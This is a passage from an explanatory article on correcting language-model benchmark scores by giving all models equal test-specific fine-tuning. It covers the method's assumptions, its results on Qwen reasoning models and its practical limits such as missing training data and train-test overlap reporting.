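They then applied the method to models that other researchers had trained to reason better. Versions of one seven-billion-parameter Qwen model had published scores averaging 27 points above the original's. After the models had the same preparation for the test, that gap almost disappeared. The comparison probably exaggerates the change, because the published scores came from other papers with their own test set-ups. One version trained on answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent advantage, so training for reasoning can produce gains that a little practice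 at the test doesn't.

### What equal preparation assumes

Both methods assume that preparation has diminishing returns, so that enough shared training brings every model to about the same level. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues state this assumption and support it by noting that their older models caught up with the newer ones. The assumption need not hold exactly. In the toy case with uneven effort, halving the differences in effort raises the correlation from 0.65 to 0.82, and cutting them by 90% raises it to 0.91.

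The methods also assume that brief fine-tuning is equivalent to exposure during a model's initial training. The comparison of older, fine-tuned models with newer ones supports this assumption for MMLU and GSM8K, but it's less certain for skills that take a long time to learn. If a developer has spent months teaching a model to plan, brief fine-tuning may not be enough for rival models to catch up, and the remaining gap would be a real difference in ability.

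Equal preparation also changes the score's meaning to what a model could do after adaptation, whereas a customer who uses the model as released benefits from whatever preparation the developer has already given it. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both scores, and a forecaster has to decide which one to use as Y. Correcting X alone is not enough if developers also prepare unevenly for the target. In the toy case, a perfectly corrected X correlates at only 0.67 with a Y that includes its own targeted effort with a variance of 1.

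The method also has practical limits. Many recent benchmarks come without training data. The reinforcement-learning version avoids most of that problem, and in one trial it took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, compared with 32 times for supervised fine-tuning. But it relies on majority votes, which work poorly for programming because correct programs can look quite different. It can also fail badly on unfamiliar tasks. When Wang and Heckel left out the initial worked question on a medical benchmark, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers. They have not yet tried the method on agent tasks, which forecasters most want to predict.

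Some commercial developers also don't easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models, so independent analysts may be unable to correct those scores. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, found no public figures for most models on how much of the test data was in the training data. Outsiders can't measure this directly without access to the training data. Preparation for a type of question is even harder to detect, because it need not include any questions from the test.
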